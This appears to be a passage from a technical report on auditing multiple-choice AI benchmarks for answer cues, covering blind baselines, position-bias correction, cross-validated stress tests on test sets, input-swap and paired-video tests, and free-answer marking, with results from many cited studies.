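The easiest test applies one fixed rule to every question, such as choosing the longest option, and compares the score with chance. On the 11,990 questions in the Ukrainian judges' exam, where chance is 25%, Ovcharov scored 27.8% by choosing the longest option, 25.3% by choosing the shortest and 28.9% by always answering A. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% when it saw only the options, so these rules missed most of the clues in the options.

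A rule about common answers works better when the auditor applies it to each kind of question separately. CV-Bench, a set of questions about photographs, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Brown and colleagues found that books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that offered them, while a bookcase was closer in none of the 42 that offered one. To find this pattern, the auditor has to think of counting correct answers by object, because counting how often A and B are correct would not reveal it.

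That is the main weakness of simple rules: they can only confirm a cue that someone already suspects.

### Asking an off-the-shelf model

The next step is to remove the input and ask an existing model for its best guess. The model can combine many weak cues without anyone having to identify them first. But it may also use world knowledge or have memorised the questions, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the dataset contains such cues.

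Results from the options alone are harder to interpret because a model may work out the missing question, as Balepur and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. In their audit, GPT-5 judged whether a guessed question matched the real one. On 271 questions that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 82% of the time. Balepur and colleagues found apparent shortcuts in 12% of the questions in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. These figures are hard to compare because a correct answer reached by luck counts as a shortcut if the guessed question is wrong, and lucky answers are less likely with MMLU-Pro's ten options than with MMLU's four.

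The judges' exam has been public since July 2024, so Ovcharov tested whether models had memorised it. He hid one distractor and asked models to supply its exact wording, which nobody could derive from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so both had probably seen some of the exam. With the question text hidden, both models were no more accurate on those items than on the rest. But this comparison used few items, so it could have missed a difference of ten points.

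The wording of the prompt matters less. Ovcharov tried five versions, including one that did not mention law and one that called the task guessing. Across these, GPT-5.6 scored between 46.3% and 52.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 31.0% and 34.3%. Replacing the letters A to D with numbers or Cyrillic letters changed the scores by less than two points.

The choice of model matters much more, as it did on EgoSchema. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. The small language model Qwen2-7B scored 34.2%, although by a slightly different measure.

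### Removing position habits

A model's tendency to favor one answer position also distorts blind scores. Llama 3.1 8B would have ranked third among the twelve models that Ovcharov first compared on the judges' exam, although nearly all of its score came from its tendency to choose A.

Subtracting the score that a habit predicts is one way to correct for this. A cleaner way is to ask each question four times, with the key in a different slot each time. Let $q_j$ be the share of times the model picks slot $j$, and let $a_j$ be its accuracy when the key is there. If the model ignores what the options say, moving the key into slot $j$ does not change how often it picks that slot. So $a_j = q_j$, and because the model always picks one of the four slots,

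$$a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 = q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 = 1$$

The four accuracies then average exactly 25%, and so sum to 1, however strong the habit is. A sum reliably above 1 means that the content of the options helped, and a model that always found the correct answer would reach 4.

Ovcharov ran this test with the question hidden, on 400 exam questions that had survived an earlier filter:

| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
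|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1% | 23.9% to 30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7% | 32.5% to 38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2% | 46.1% to 54.2% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest position bias, picking the last slot 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the key first to 65.0% with the key last, so a single run could have put it well below or well above chance, depending on where the keys were. But for every slot, its accuracy with the key there was higher than the rate at which it picked that slot, so it was also using the content. Nova Pro's sum is slightly above 1, but its interval includes 25%, so luck could explain the excess.

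GPT-5.6 picked the four answer positions almost equally often and scored about 50% wherever the correct answer was, so shuffling the options would not lower its score.

The test takes four times as many runs as an ordinary blind test. If that is too many, an auditor can put the key in each slot for a quarter of the questions and ask each question once, which gives the same average score with more random error. Loginova and colleagues instead correct the habit in a video model by calibrating its answers afterwards. This also raised accuracy in their tests, but an auditor only needs to keep the habit from affecting the measurement.

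### Training a model without the input

*Blind fine-tuning* trains a model on only the questions and answer options, with the input removed, then tests it on held-out questions that also lack the input. If the model does better than it did before training, it has learned something from the text that it did not know or use before.

Chandak and colleagues also hid the question and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on lists of options. They used a benchmark's training set if it had one, and otherwise trained on a random half of the test questions and tested on the other half. The last column below shows where each score falls between chance and 100%, which makes benchmarks with different numbers of options easier to compare.

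| Benchmark | Chance | Trained on options alone | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

A blind run with off-the-shelf models can mislead an auditor about which of two datasets has the stronger cues. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag meant to exclude questions with known problems. Off-the-shelf models find the answers from the options alone less often on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored six points higher on GoldenSwag.

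Some of the cues are obvious once pointed out. Chandak and colleagues looked at MMLU-Pro questions that their model had answered correctly and found a chemistry question in which nine of the ten options were numbers followed by the unit J/K, while the correct answer was a plain "0". In a biology question, the correct answer was much longer than the others, listing six parts of a cell where most options listed three. The model could have used these cues, but nobody checked whether it did.

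A weak model can make a leaky dataset look clean even after training. DeBERTa, an older language model with about 500 million parameters, scored about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which have ten options, it failed to learn even the training questions and scored no better than always giving the same answer. An auditor should therefore check that the model can fit its training data before treating a score near chance as evidence that the dataset is clean.

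Hiding the question limits the test to cues in the options, because the model can no longer simply answer from knowledge. It also hides any cue that links the question to the correct answer, such as a rare word that appears in both. Running the test with and without the question would separate the two kinds of cue.

### A trained blind baseline for questions about gaze

Blind fine-tuning can also give reassuring results. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LookAnything*, built a dataset of 311,000 questions about where people in images are looking. They trained a model on the dataset's training questions with every image masked, and compared it with an off-the-shelf model of the same size and with their own model, which had trained with the images:

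| Task | Chance | Trained without images | Off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL-2B | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person closer than what they look at? | 50% | 49.4% | 55.0% | 92.4% |
| In which of four directions are they looking? | 25% | 26.9% | 23.7% | 86.3% |
| Are they looking at the camera? | 50% | 59.3% | 66.0% | 84.7% |
| What are they looking at? | 20% | 40.6% | 39.4% | 76.4% |

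On the first two tasks, the model trained without images stayed close to chance. These tasks use the same few answers for every question, and each answer is about equally common in the test set, so a model without images has little to learn. Tang and colleagues conclude that the whole dataset is free of simple language shortcuts.

The last two rows are weaker evidence for that conclusion. The researchers masked the images during training but provided them during testing, so this was not a clean blind test. A score of 40.6% is twice the chance level, and the model may have reached it by using the image, a cue, or both. The way the options were made gives some reason to suspect a cue. A language model wrote some of the distractors by changing one to four details of the correct description, which can make the key the option most similar to the others, as in the van example. In the eye-contact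 task, one answer may be more common than the other. Testing the same model with the images masked would resolve most of these doubts.

### Training on the test set itself

Most image and video benchmarks have only a test set, so there is nothing to train the blind model on. A separate training set can also miss quirks that arose when the builders selected or filtered the test questions. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend training on the test questions, in a way that never asks the model about a question it has trained on. They call the procedure the *Test-set Stress-Test*:

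1. Remove the images or videos, leaving only the questions and options.
2. Divide the questions at random into five equal groups, called folds.
3. Fine-tune a language model on four of the folds, including the correct answers.
4. Use that model to answer the questions in the fifth fold, and record the probability it gives to each key.
5. Start again from the original model and leave out a different fold, until every fold has had its turn.

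The probability recorded for question $x$ is its *bias score*, $s(x)$. Let $s_0(x)$ be the probability that the same model gave to the key before any training. For a benchmark with $N$ questions, the overall score $T$ and the gain from training $\Delta$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x s(x), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \left[s(x) - s_0(x)\right]$$

Questions that ask for a number have no options, so the model earns credit according to how close its answer is. The designer may want to rewrite or remove questions with a high bias score.

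Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B and trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. The whole procedure took 36 minutes on one processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. They report these scores:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 |
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7% | 42.7% | +17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5% | 39.1% | +13.6 |
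| Video-MME | 29.2% | 33.4% | +4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice only | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 |

The large gains are on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, which use question templates. MMStar is a control, because its makers selected questions that need the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, and both scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the ordinary blind test could not have distinguished the two benchmarks. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by more than twice as much as the MMStar score.

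On MMMU, training added nothing, yet GPT-4o can answer half of the questions without the image. This is probably because GPT-4o knows the subjects, while a few hundred questions on different topics teach a smaller model very little about them. A small gain from training therefore shows only that the test questions have few learnable patterns in common, so the designer still needs to know the blind score of a strong off-the-shelf model.

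The size of a gain depends heavily on the set-up. In an earlier version of the study, Brown and colleagues reported gains from 40.1% to 73.4% on CV-Bench and from 25.0% to 56.4% on VSI-Bench, compared with 8.6 points on MMMU and 6.4 on Video-MME. For that version, they used a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained it for three passes through the data instead of one. The template-based benchmarks had by far the largest gains in both versions. This pattern is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

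The result can also depend on the scoring method. A model that gave the key a probability of 40% and each of three distractors 20% on every question would choose correctly every time, but its average probability for the key would be only 40%. On MMMU, training lowered the key's average probability by 0.7 points but raised the share of correct choices by 5.4 points.

Part of a gain may also come from learning the answer format. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its reply with a word instead of a letter. Brown and colleagues gave those replies the credit that a random guess would earn. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 points to 18.4, but the extra 5.3 points would have shown only that the model had learned the format.

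When a dataset has several questions about the same video of a room, random folds might let a model learn something from some of them that helps it answer the others. Designers can check for this by keeping all the questions about a room in the same fold. On VSI-Bench, this reduced the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of the gain came from patterns shared across rooms.

### A random forest that names the cue

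The language model's score shows that a pattern exists but not what the pattern is. To identify it, Brown and colleagues repeated the procedure with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. A random forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, but it cannot take text as input, so the researchers have to turn each question into a list of features, such as which objects it names and how large those objects were in the training folds.

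Each feature then gets an importance score for its contribution to the forest's predictions. For VSI-Bench's questions about object size, the average size of that kind of object in the other questions had an importance of 0.968 out of a total of 1. Dishwashers had high bias scores because they are nearly all the same size, while ceiling lights had low scores because their sizes varied widely, with a mean of 72 cm and a standard deviation of 56 cm. A designer can use these results to decide what to change, for example by including appliances of more varied sizes.

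The method also works for cues in the answer options, which size questions don't have. For questions about the order in which objects appear, the researchers counted how often each object had come first, second and so on in the correct answers of the training folds. The forest could then compare the order in each option with those counts.

Brown and colleagues found that the forest scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench overall, compared with 34.0% for always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. The forest benefited more than the language model from training on other questions about the same rooms, and its score fell to 38.8% when all the questions about a room were in the same fold. Scores on questions about order of appearance fell the most. On CV-Bench, the forest scored 56.1%, compared with 41.8% for chance, and grouping the questions by image made almost no difference.

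A carelessly designed feature can make the audit worthless by giving the forest information about the answer it is supposed to predict. This happens if the feature for a question is the frequency of *its own* correct answer. To check for this, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that none of that fold's features change.

The forest can identify only the cues that someone has built into a feature, so it shares some of the weakness of simple rules. It also ranks questions quite differently from the language model, and there was little overlap between the questions each method selected for removal from a benchmark.

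### Why the score is only a lower limit

Apart from random error, a dataset leaks at least as much as a trained blind model's score suggests. It could leak more, because a larger model or more training might find a better strategy.

The number of questions also limits the search. With five folds, the model trains on about 4,100 questions from VSI-Bench but fewer than 700 from MMMU. In the study by Shin and colleagues, blind accuracy kept rising as the training set grew, so a small benchmark may seem to give away fewer answers than a large one built the same way. For synthetic data, the ordinary training set can therefore be more useful than the test set. The driving study had about 58,000 training questions and only 1,796 test questions, all from the same generator. Blind fine-tuning on the larger set would give a model far more chances to learn the generator's patterns, although it could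 miss patterns found only in the test set.

Blind tests also cannot find cues that depend on the input. Suppose the correct answer is the longest option whenever a video is dark, and the shortest whenever it is bright. If half the videos are dark, length does not help a blind model choose between the longest and the shortest option. A model that sees the video could answer every question from the video's brightness and the lengths of the options, without following anything that happens in the video.

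The score also does not predict how a given model will do on the benchmark, because the blind model was trained on the correct answers to four fifths of the test, which an honest competitor would never see. But a model trained on questions from the same generator can learn many of the same patterns. After such training, LLaVA-Video-7B scored 44.7% on VSI-Bench without the video, close to the 42.7% that Qwen2-7B reached in the stress test.

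### How many questions does an audit need?

With 400 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random will score within about four points of 25% in 95% of cases. With 8,128 questions, that margin shrinks to about one point. Ovcharov tested his models on exam sets of both sizes. On the smaller set, nine models appeared to score at chance. On the larger set, one of those nine, DeepSeek R1, scored 1.5 points more than its habit of favoring certain answer positions predicted, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.4 points.

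For four options, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of $\delta$ over chance is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{0.25 \times 0.75 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{1.47}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting an excess of five points takes about 590 questions, and detecting an excess of two points takes about 3,700. A few hundred questions are enough to find a cue like the one in the driving study, but not to rule out weak cues.

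Testing more models on the same small sample does not solve this. Ovcharov's 400 questions happened to be slightly easier to guess than the full set, which raised the models' scores by about one point on average. The sample should also be random, because the exam file is sorted by area of law and 74% of its first 2,000 questions are about administrative law.

An audit also benefits from a dataset on which a blind model should fail. Ovcharov used 1,655 Swiss law exam questions whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". With the question hidden, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8%. A score well above 25% would have been a reason to look for a mistake in the procedure or an uneven answer key.

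| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Cues that someone has thought of, such as length or a common answer | Any other cue, including most relations between options |
| Off-the-shelf blind run | Answers that a model can find with its existing knowledge and habits | Cues that a model has to learn from the dataset |
| Key in each slot in turn | Whether a blind score comes from the content of the options or from a position habit | Which part of the content helped, and whether it was a cue or knowledge |
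| Blind fine-tuning on a training set | Learnable patterns that the training and test questions share | Quirks found only in the test set, and patterns too hard for the chosen model |
| Test-set Stress-Test with a language model | Learnable patterns within the test set, with a bias score for every question | Patterns that need more examples than the test set has, and cues that depend on the input |
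| Test-set Stress-Test with a random forest | Which of the listed features give answers away | Cues that none of the features describe |

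## Which tests show that a trained model uses the input?

A high blind score shows that a model can answer without the input, but the model may still use the input when given it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. A learner who sees only part of each example has to rely on the giveaways, but one who sees the whole example may still learn the proper method.

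### Combining a prior with evidence

A good reasoner would use both the text and the video. Let $T$ be the question and options, $V$ the video and $K$ the position of the key. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(K=j \mid T, V) \propto P(K=j \mid T) \times P(V \mid K=j, T)$$

Consider a reasoner that combines what the text suggests with how well the video fits each option. Suppose that, based on the text alone, option A has a 90% chance of being correct, B 4%, and C and D 3% each. If the video is 500 times more likely under B than under any other option, B's probability rises to 95%. If the video is blurred and only five times more likely under B, A stays ahead at 78%. This reasoner would choose A if it saw only the text, but it follows the video when the video is clear.

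This is a better defense of a model that uses world knowledge than of one that has learned a generator's phrasing, because in the second case the 90% figure holds only for that generator's questions.

Models can also do well without the question by reasoning sensibly about the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the options from three text benchmarks. They then read 180 of the explanations that three of the models wrote for one benchmark of school science questions. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with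 9% when it answered incorrectly.

A model's written explanation may not reflect how it chose its answer, although the explanations in this experiment passed three standard checks. The models also had not trained on the benchmark's own answers, so the results are weak evidence of how a fine-tuned model reaches its blind score.

In a more direct test, Srikanth and Rudinger fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence often gives away the label. The model scored 91% with both sentences, and a version trained on only one sentence scored 70%. They then took examples that a simpler model had labelled correctly, most of which probably had a giveaway, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the second sentence would keep giving the old label.

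RoBERTa averaged 73% on the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs, so it was using the first sentence. But it scored only 42% on the 50 pairs whose label changed from "neutral" to "entailment". On a related dataset, it sometimes still predicted the old label with high confidence, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to strong cues in the unchanged text.

### A low blind score is not a guarantee either

Blind tests miss any shortcut that depends on the input, as in the earlier example of dark and bright videos. Feng and colleagues constructed a case in text by adding one code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair. The first sentence gets A, C or E, the second gets B, D or F, and the combination determines the label:

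| | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| First sentence has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| First sentence has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once. If the nine combinations are equally common, a model given only one code word can get at most one in three answers right on average, but a model given both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

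Feng and colleagues found a milder version in the real SNLI data. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the examples the other model had missed. One of these paired "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". The training data contained several children smiling at cameras, so the model correctly chose "contradiction", a reasonable guess that it made without reading the rest of the first sentence.

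A model can depend on the input without doing the intended task. To find out what it depends on, a researcher has to change the input and see how the answer changes.

### Swapping in another input

In the van example from the start of this report, the van moves out of the parking lane, so B is the correct answer. A researcher can replace the clip with one in which a white van makes a U-turn and keep the question and options the same. A is then correct, but any cue in the wording still points to B.

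Suppose one model recognises the manoeuvre in 90% of clips and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Another ignores the clip and follows a cue that identifies the original key in 92% of questions. In the other 8%, the cue points to each distractor equally often. Their scores on the original clips are almost the same, but the swap separates them:

| | Original clip: correct | Swapped clip: new correct answer | Swapped clip: old key | Swapped clip: another option |
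|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded model | 90% | 90% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Cue-led model | 92% | 2.7% | 92% | 5.3% |

The share of answers that stay with the old key is as informative as the accuracy. A model that just finds the new clips hard to read would spread its mistakes over all the wrong options, while a model that relies on cues would keep choosing the old key. A model that keeps choosing the old key may still have seen some sign of the U-turn but given the text more weight, like the reasoner with the blurred video.

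The new clip has to fit the question and make exactly one option true. If the clip is chosen at random, often none of the options will be true, so no choice would show that the model had understood the clip. Suitable clips are easiest to find when many clips share a short list of possible answers, as in the driving study by Kulgod and colleagues.

Random swaps work better in tasks that have a label for unrelated inputs. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used them on ten datasets. On MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, they replaced the first sentence with one from a different pair. This almost always made the two sentences unrelated, so the right label was "neutral". They counted how often a model that had given a label other than "neutral" changed its answer after the swap.

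When Elazar and colleagues replaced part of the input with text from a random example, fine-tuned models changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time on MNLI, but more than 95% of the time on three reading comprehension datasets. Yet relative to a simple baseline, models without the passage did at least as well on those datasets as models with only one sentence of each pair did on MNLI, so accuracy without the full input was a poor guide to how much a model used the input. The test may have been easier for reading comprehension, because a random passage often lacks the people and places in the question. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on the test just by checking for shared words.

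A model's accuracy can rise while its use of the input falls. GPT-3 changed its answer on 92.9% of the MNLI swaps with no worked examples in its prompt, but on only 62.0% with nine examples, although its ordinary accuracy was higher with the nine examples.

Elazar and colleagues also swapped the photographs in a visual question answering dataset. Two fine-tuned models changed their answers about 64% of the time. In a hand check of 25 swaps, the old answer was still right for four, so some of the unchanged answers were legitimate.

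### A swap with the new answer among the options

*SyncRA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models connect what they hear with what they see. It uses a swap test in which the new correct answer is always among the options. In one video, the narrator says "heart failure" while an anatomical model of a heart is on screen. The question asks which scene is visible during that phrase, and all four options describe scenes from the same video.

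Xu and colleagues made three altered versions of each video by swapping sections of the soundtrack, the picture, or both together. Swapping only one changes the correct answer, but swapping both leaves it the same because the original pairing just moves to another time. A model that always gave the original answer would be right on two of the four versions. The researchers give credit only if the model gets all four right, so that strategy would earn no credit, and independent random guesses would earn it one time in 256.

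They tested four models on 400 phrases from 100 videos, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers about other videos:

| Model | All four right, off the shelf | All four right, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.25% | 11.00% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 35.50% | 57.25% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 13.25% | 34.00% |
| Nemotron | 0.50% | 6.00% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved every model, but most of the failures remained. Adding training on which sounds and pictures occur together raised Qwen3-Omni's score to 62.5%, so the model was capable of learning the task.

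The strict scoring makes these results look worse than ordinary accuracy would. A model that was right 76% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would get all four right only 33% of the time. So a low score alone does not show that a model ignores the change. The wrong answers are better evidence. Xu and colleagues found that the models often answered as if the original pairing were still in place.

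A model's errors can also be informative when the video is unedited. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) introduces 320 questions about videos that average 15 minutes. Each question has a marked distractor that seems right to someone who has seen only the question, or only a short, striking part of the video. A model that keeps choosing the marked distractors probably relies on one of these partial views. But these distractors are plausible by design, so a model that processed the whole video but misinterpreted it may also choose them.

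### Paired videos with opposite answers

A benchmark can test whether a model uses the input by asking the same question about two inputs that have different answers. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili et al., 2025) contains 55,000 questions about physical events. The questions come in pairs with the same wording, similar videos and opposite answers, and a model earns credit only if it gets both right. People scored 92.9%, while the best open model in June 2025 scored 40.2%.

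A blind model sees identical text both times. Suppose it chooses one answer with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, independently each time. It needs to give one answer for the first video and the other for the second, so its chance of getting both right is

$$p(1-p) \leq \frac{1}{4}$$

Random guessing gives the maximum of 25%. A model with a strong cue would choose the same answer almost every time and score close to zero. It would still get 50% of the individual questions right, because each answer is right for one video in each pair.

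The best open model's 40.2% is therefore more than any blind strategy could score on average, but it shows limited skill. If the model used the videos to answer some pairs correctly and guessed at random on the rest, it used the videos for about 20% of all pairs. If it gave the same answer to both videos in each remaining pair instead of guessing, that share is about 40%.

Some paired tests ask more than one question about each pair. Each TimeBlind item has two nearly identical videos and two questions, and the answer to each question flips between the videos. A model must get all four answers right to earn credit, so random guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. *ORDO* (2026), a paper on training models to notice the order of events, reports that TimeBlind's 600 items contain only 280 distinct pairs of videos. A confidence interval that treated all 600 items as independent would probably be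 too narrow.

*ORDO* also reports a gain that option cues could not produce. Vinoground pairs videos with captions that use the same words in a different order. The paper's training method raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on individual Vinoground questions from 76.2% to 83.9%, and the share of pairs with both answers right rose by 14 to 16 points. Each pair of captions appears once with each video, so a preference for one caption's wording could not raise accuracy above 50%.

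Paired tests still allow visual shortcuts. If vans turning left were always filmed in the morning and vans turning right in the evening, a model could get both answers right from the light. Test builders therefore try to keep the two videos as similar as possible apart from what determines the answer.

### Taking the options away

A model cannot use option cues if it never sees the options. In *answer matching*, which Chandak and colleagues recommend, a model answers in its own words and a second model compares the answer with the answer key. On a set of mathematics problems, a small matching model's agreement with a program that checks the answers was 0.97 on Scott's π, a measure that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Multiple-choice marking of the same model on the same problems scored only 0.26, mostly because the model got credit for problems it could not solve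 without seeing the options.

Many multiple-choice questions can't be used without their options. "Which of these best describes the clip?" has no single answer, and other questions don't make clear how specific the answer should be. Chandak and colleagues filtered two text benchmarks to keep only questions that were specific enough and had one correct answer, which removed more than half of them. On the remaining questions from one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, models scored over 20% lower when they wrote their own answers than when they chose from options.

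Such a drop does not prove that the models used cues. Suppose a model can detect that the van pulls out, but not whether it left a parking lane or changed driving lanes. Without options, it might answer "changes lane" and be wrong. With the four options from the example, it would be right, because only the parking-lane answer fits what it detected. It would have used the video to rule out the other options, and could have done so even if the wording contained no cue.

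The method of marking free answers can also cause much of the drop. Piercy and colleagues compared several methods, using Gemini 3.6 Flash to answer questions about videos. Two other models rated each free answer from 0 to 100, and ratings of at least 80 counted as correct. In a separate test, a model that had not seen the video matched each free answer to the closest option.

| Benchmark | With options | Free answer, Claude as judge | Free answer, GPT as judge | Free answer matched to an option |
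|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

On EgoSchema, accuracy fell by 58 points when Claude judged the answers, but by less than seven when a matching model chose the option closest to each answer. Most of the 58 points therefore came from how strictly the judge compared the answer with the key. Across the benchmarks and systems in the study, changing which ratings counted as correct raised the average drop from 13 points to 42. However, the matching model sees the options, so a cue in them could influence its choice when an answer is vague.

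A more useful test for a fine-tuned model is to compare its free-form answers before and after training. If they improve along with the multiple-choice score, the model has learned more than how to choose between options. If they don't improve, the model may have learned a cue, or training it to output single letters may have made it worse at writing answers.

### Revealing the options at the last step

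Some systems search a video in several steps, choosing which parts to inspect before they answer. The options could help such a system decide where to look. Piercy and colleagues test this with *Option-Delayed Replay*:

1. The system searches the video without the options, and the researchers save every step.
2. They return to a saved point, either halfway through or at the end, and reveal the options.
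3. From halfway, the system can continue searching. At the end, it has to choose an option using what it has already found.

Across all 18 combinations of three systems and six benchmarks, revealing the options only at the last step gave a score within 3.4 points of the usual multiple-choice score. One system scored 81.0% on EgoSchema with the options from the start and 80.8% with them only at the end, but at most 24.2% with free-form answers. The options therefore helped it mainly to choose an answer and did little to improve its search.

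Revealing the answer options halfway changed how one system searched. The share of next steps in which it searched for a new clip rose from 4.0% to 10.1%, while the share in which it inspected frames fell from 76.2% to 70.2%. It did not systematically move to a different part of the video or stop earlier.

The method prevents the options from guiding the search, but it cannot show whether a cue guided the final choice. As Piercy and colleagues acknowledge, a system could do well at the last step either by recognising the right answer from its notes or by spotting a cue in the wording. Replacing the saved notes with notes from another video, whose correct answer is also among the options, would help to show which it did.

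### Different distractors and outside data

Another way to test for option cues is to keep the clips, questions and keys but have someone else write the distractors. If a model relies on the first writer's habits, its accuracy should fall. It might also fall because the new distractors are harder, so the researcher needs to test a comparison model that has not trained on the first set. Let $F$ and $F'$ be the trained model's accuracy with the old and new distractors, and $F_0$ and $F'_0$ the comparison model's. The extra loss is

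$$(F - F') - (F_0 - F'_0)$$

If the trained model fell from 90% to 60% and the comparison model from 50% to 45%, the extra loss would be 25 points. This is only a rough estimate, because a model near chance cannot fall much further. Testing with distractors from another language model is also weak, since different models tend to write similar distractors. People could write the distractors instead, or the researcher could use correct answers from other questions.

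In the driving study, this would mean giving the rebuilt questions to the model trained on Gemini's distractors. The model trained on the rebuilt questions scored 75.7%, and a score near that would mean the first model had learned about as much from the videos. A score near the off-the-shelf model's 24.4% would mean it had learned almost nothing it could use without Gemini's distractors.

Outside data has different videos, questions and distractors from the training data. A gain on such data is good evidence of a general skill, as long as the blind score does not rise by a similar amount. A failure is harder to interpret, because the new videos may just be difficult or unfamiliar.

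### Choosing a blank input

Removing the input also gives the model something unlike its training data. Elazar and colleagues argue that this makes the result ambiguous, since an unchanged or changed answer may only reflect how the model handles unfamiliar material. The kinds of blank input have different weaknesses:

| Input | What the model receives | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Only the text | The model may decline to answer, or answer in a different way from usual |
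| Black frames or a zeroed signal | A video with no content | The emptiness can itself point to an answer, as "agent not visible" did in the driving study |
| Random clip | An ordinary video that does not fit the question | A model that uses the video may follow false evidence and score below chance |

Using a black video instead of no video often makes little difference for off-the-shelf models. Piercy and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy under the two conditions differed by at most 4.1 points on all six benchmarks. The largest difference was on QBench-Video, where it scored 53.5% with a black video and 49.4% with none. That benchmark asks about video quality, so the black screen may have counted as evidence. On LVBench, the model scored lower with a black video (37.6%) than with none (40.4%).

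Replacing the video with a random clip is more useful if the model can answer that the clip doesn't fit the question. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about videos of dementia care, uses this idea in training. It adds a copy of each question with frames from an unrelated clip and "insufficient visual evidence" as the correct answer. A model that answers from the question alone gets the copy wrong. However, the unrelated clip always shows a different category of symptom, so a model could succeed by recognising the general topic without checking the details.

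### Which part of the video does the model use?

Even a model that depends on the video may need only a small part of it. Lee compared black screens, single frames, shuffled frames and normal videos. Most of the benefit came from having several different frames. Putting them in the right order added almost nothing for 16 open models. On Video-MME, three models gained 38 to 46 points from the video on questions about the attributes of objects and people, but only 0 to 9 points on questions about time.

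*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 51 benchmarks. Models typically kept 96% of their full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when they saw only a continuous tenth of the video. A large blind gap would therefore not show that a model had followed events in order.

Song and colleagues suggest subtracting the accuracy of the best shortcut from a model's score. If the model scores 80% and the best system given shuffled frames scores 60%, the shortcut does not explain the remaining 20 points. They note that this rules out only the shortcuts someone has tested. Comparing two systems also cannot show how the first one reached its answers, so the same model should be tested on both the original and the shuffled frames.

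### A practical order of tests

It makes sense to start with tests that reuse existing questions, then move on to those that need new videos or text. Each model should be tested with them before and after fine-tuning.

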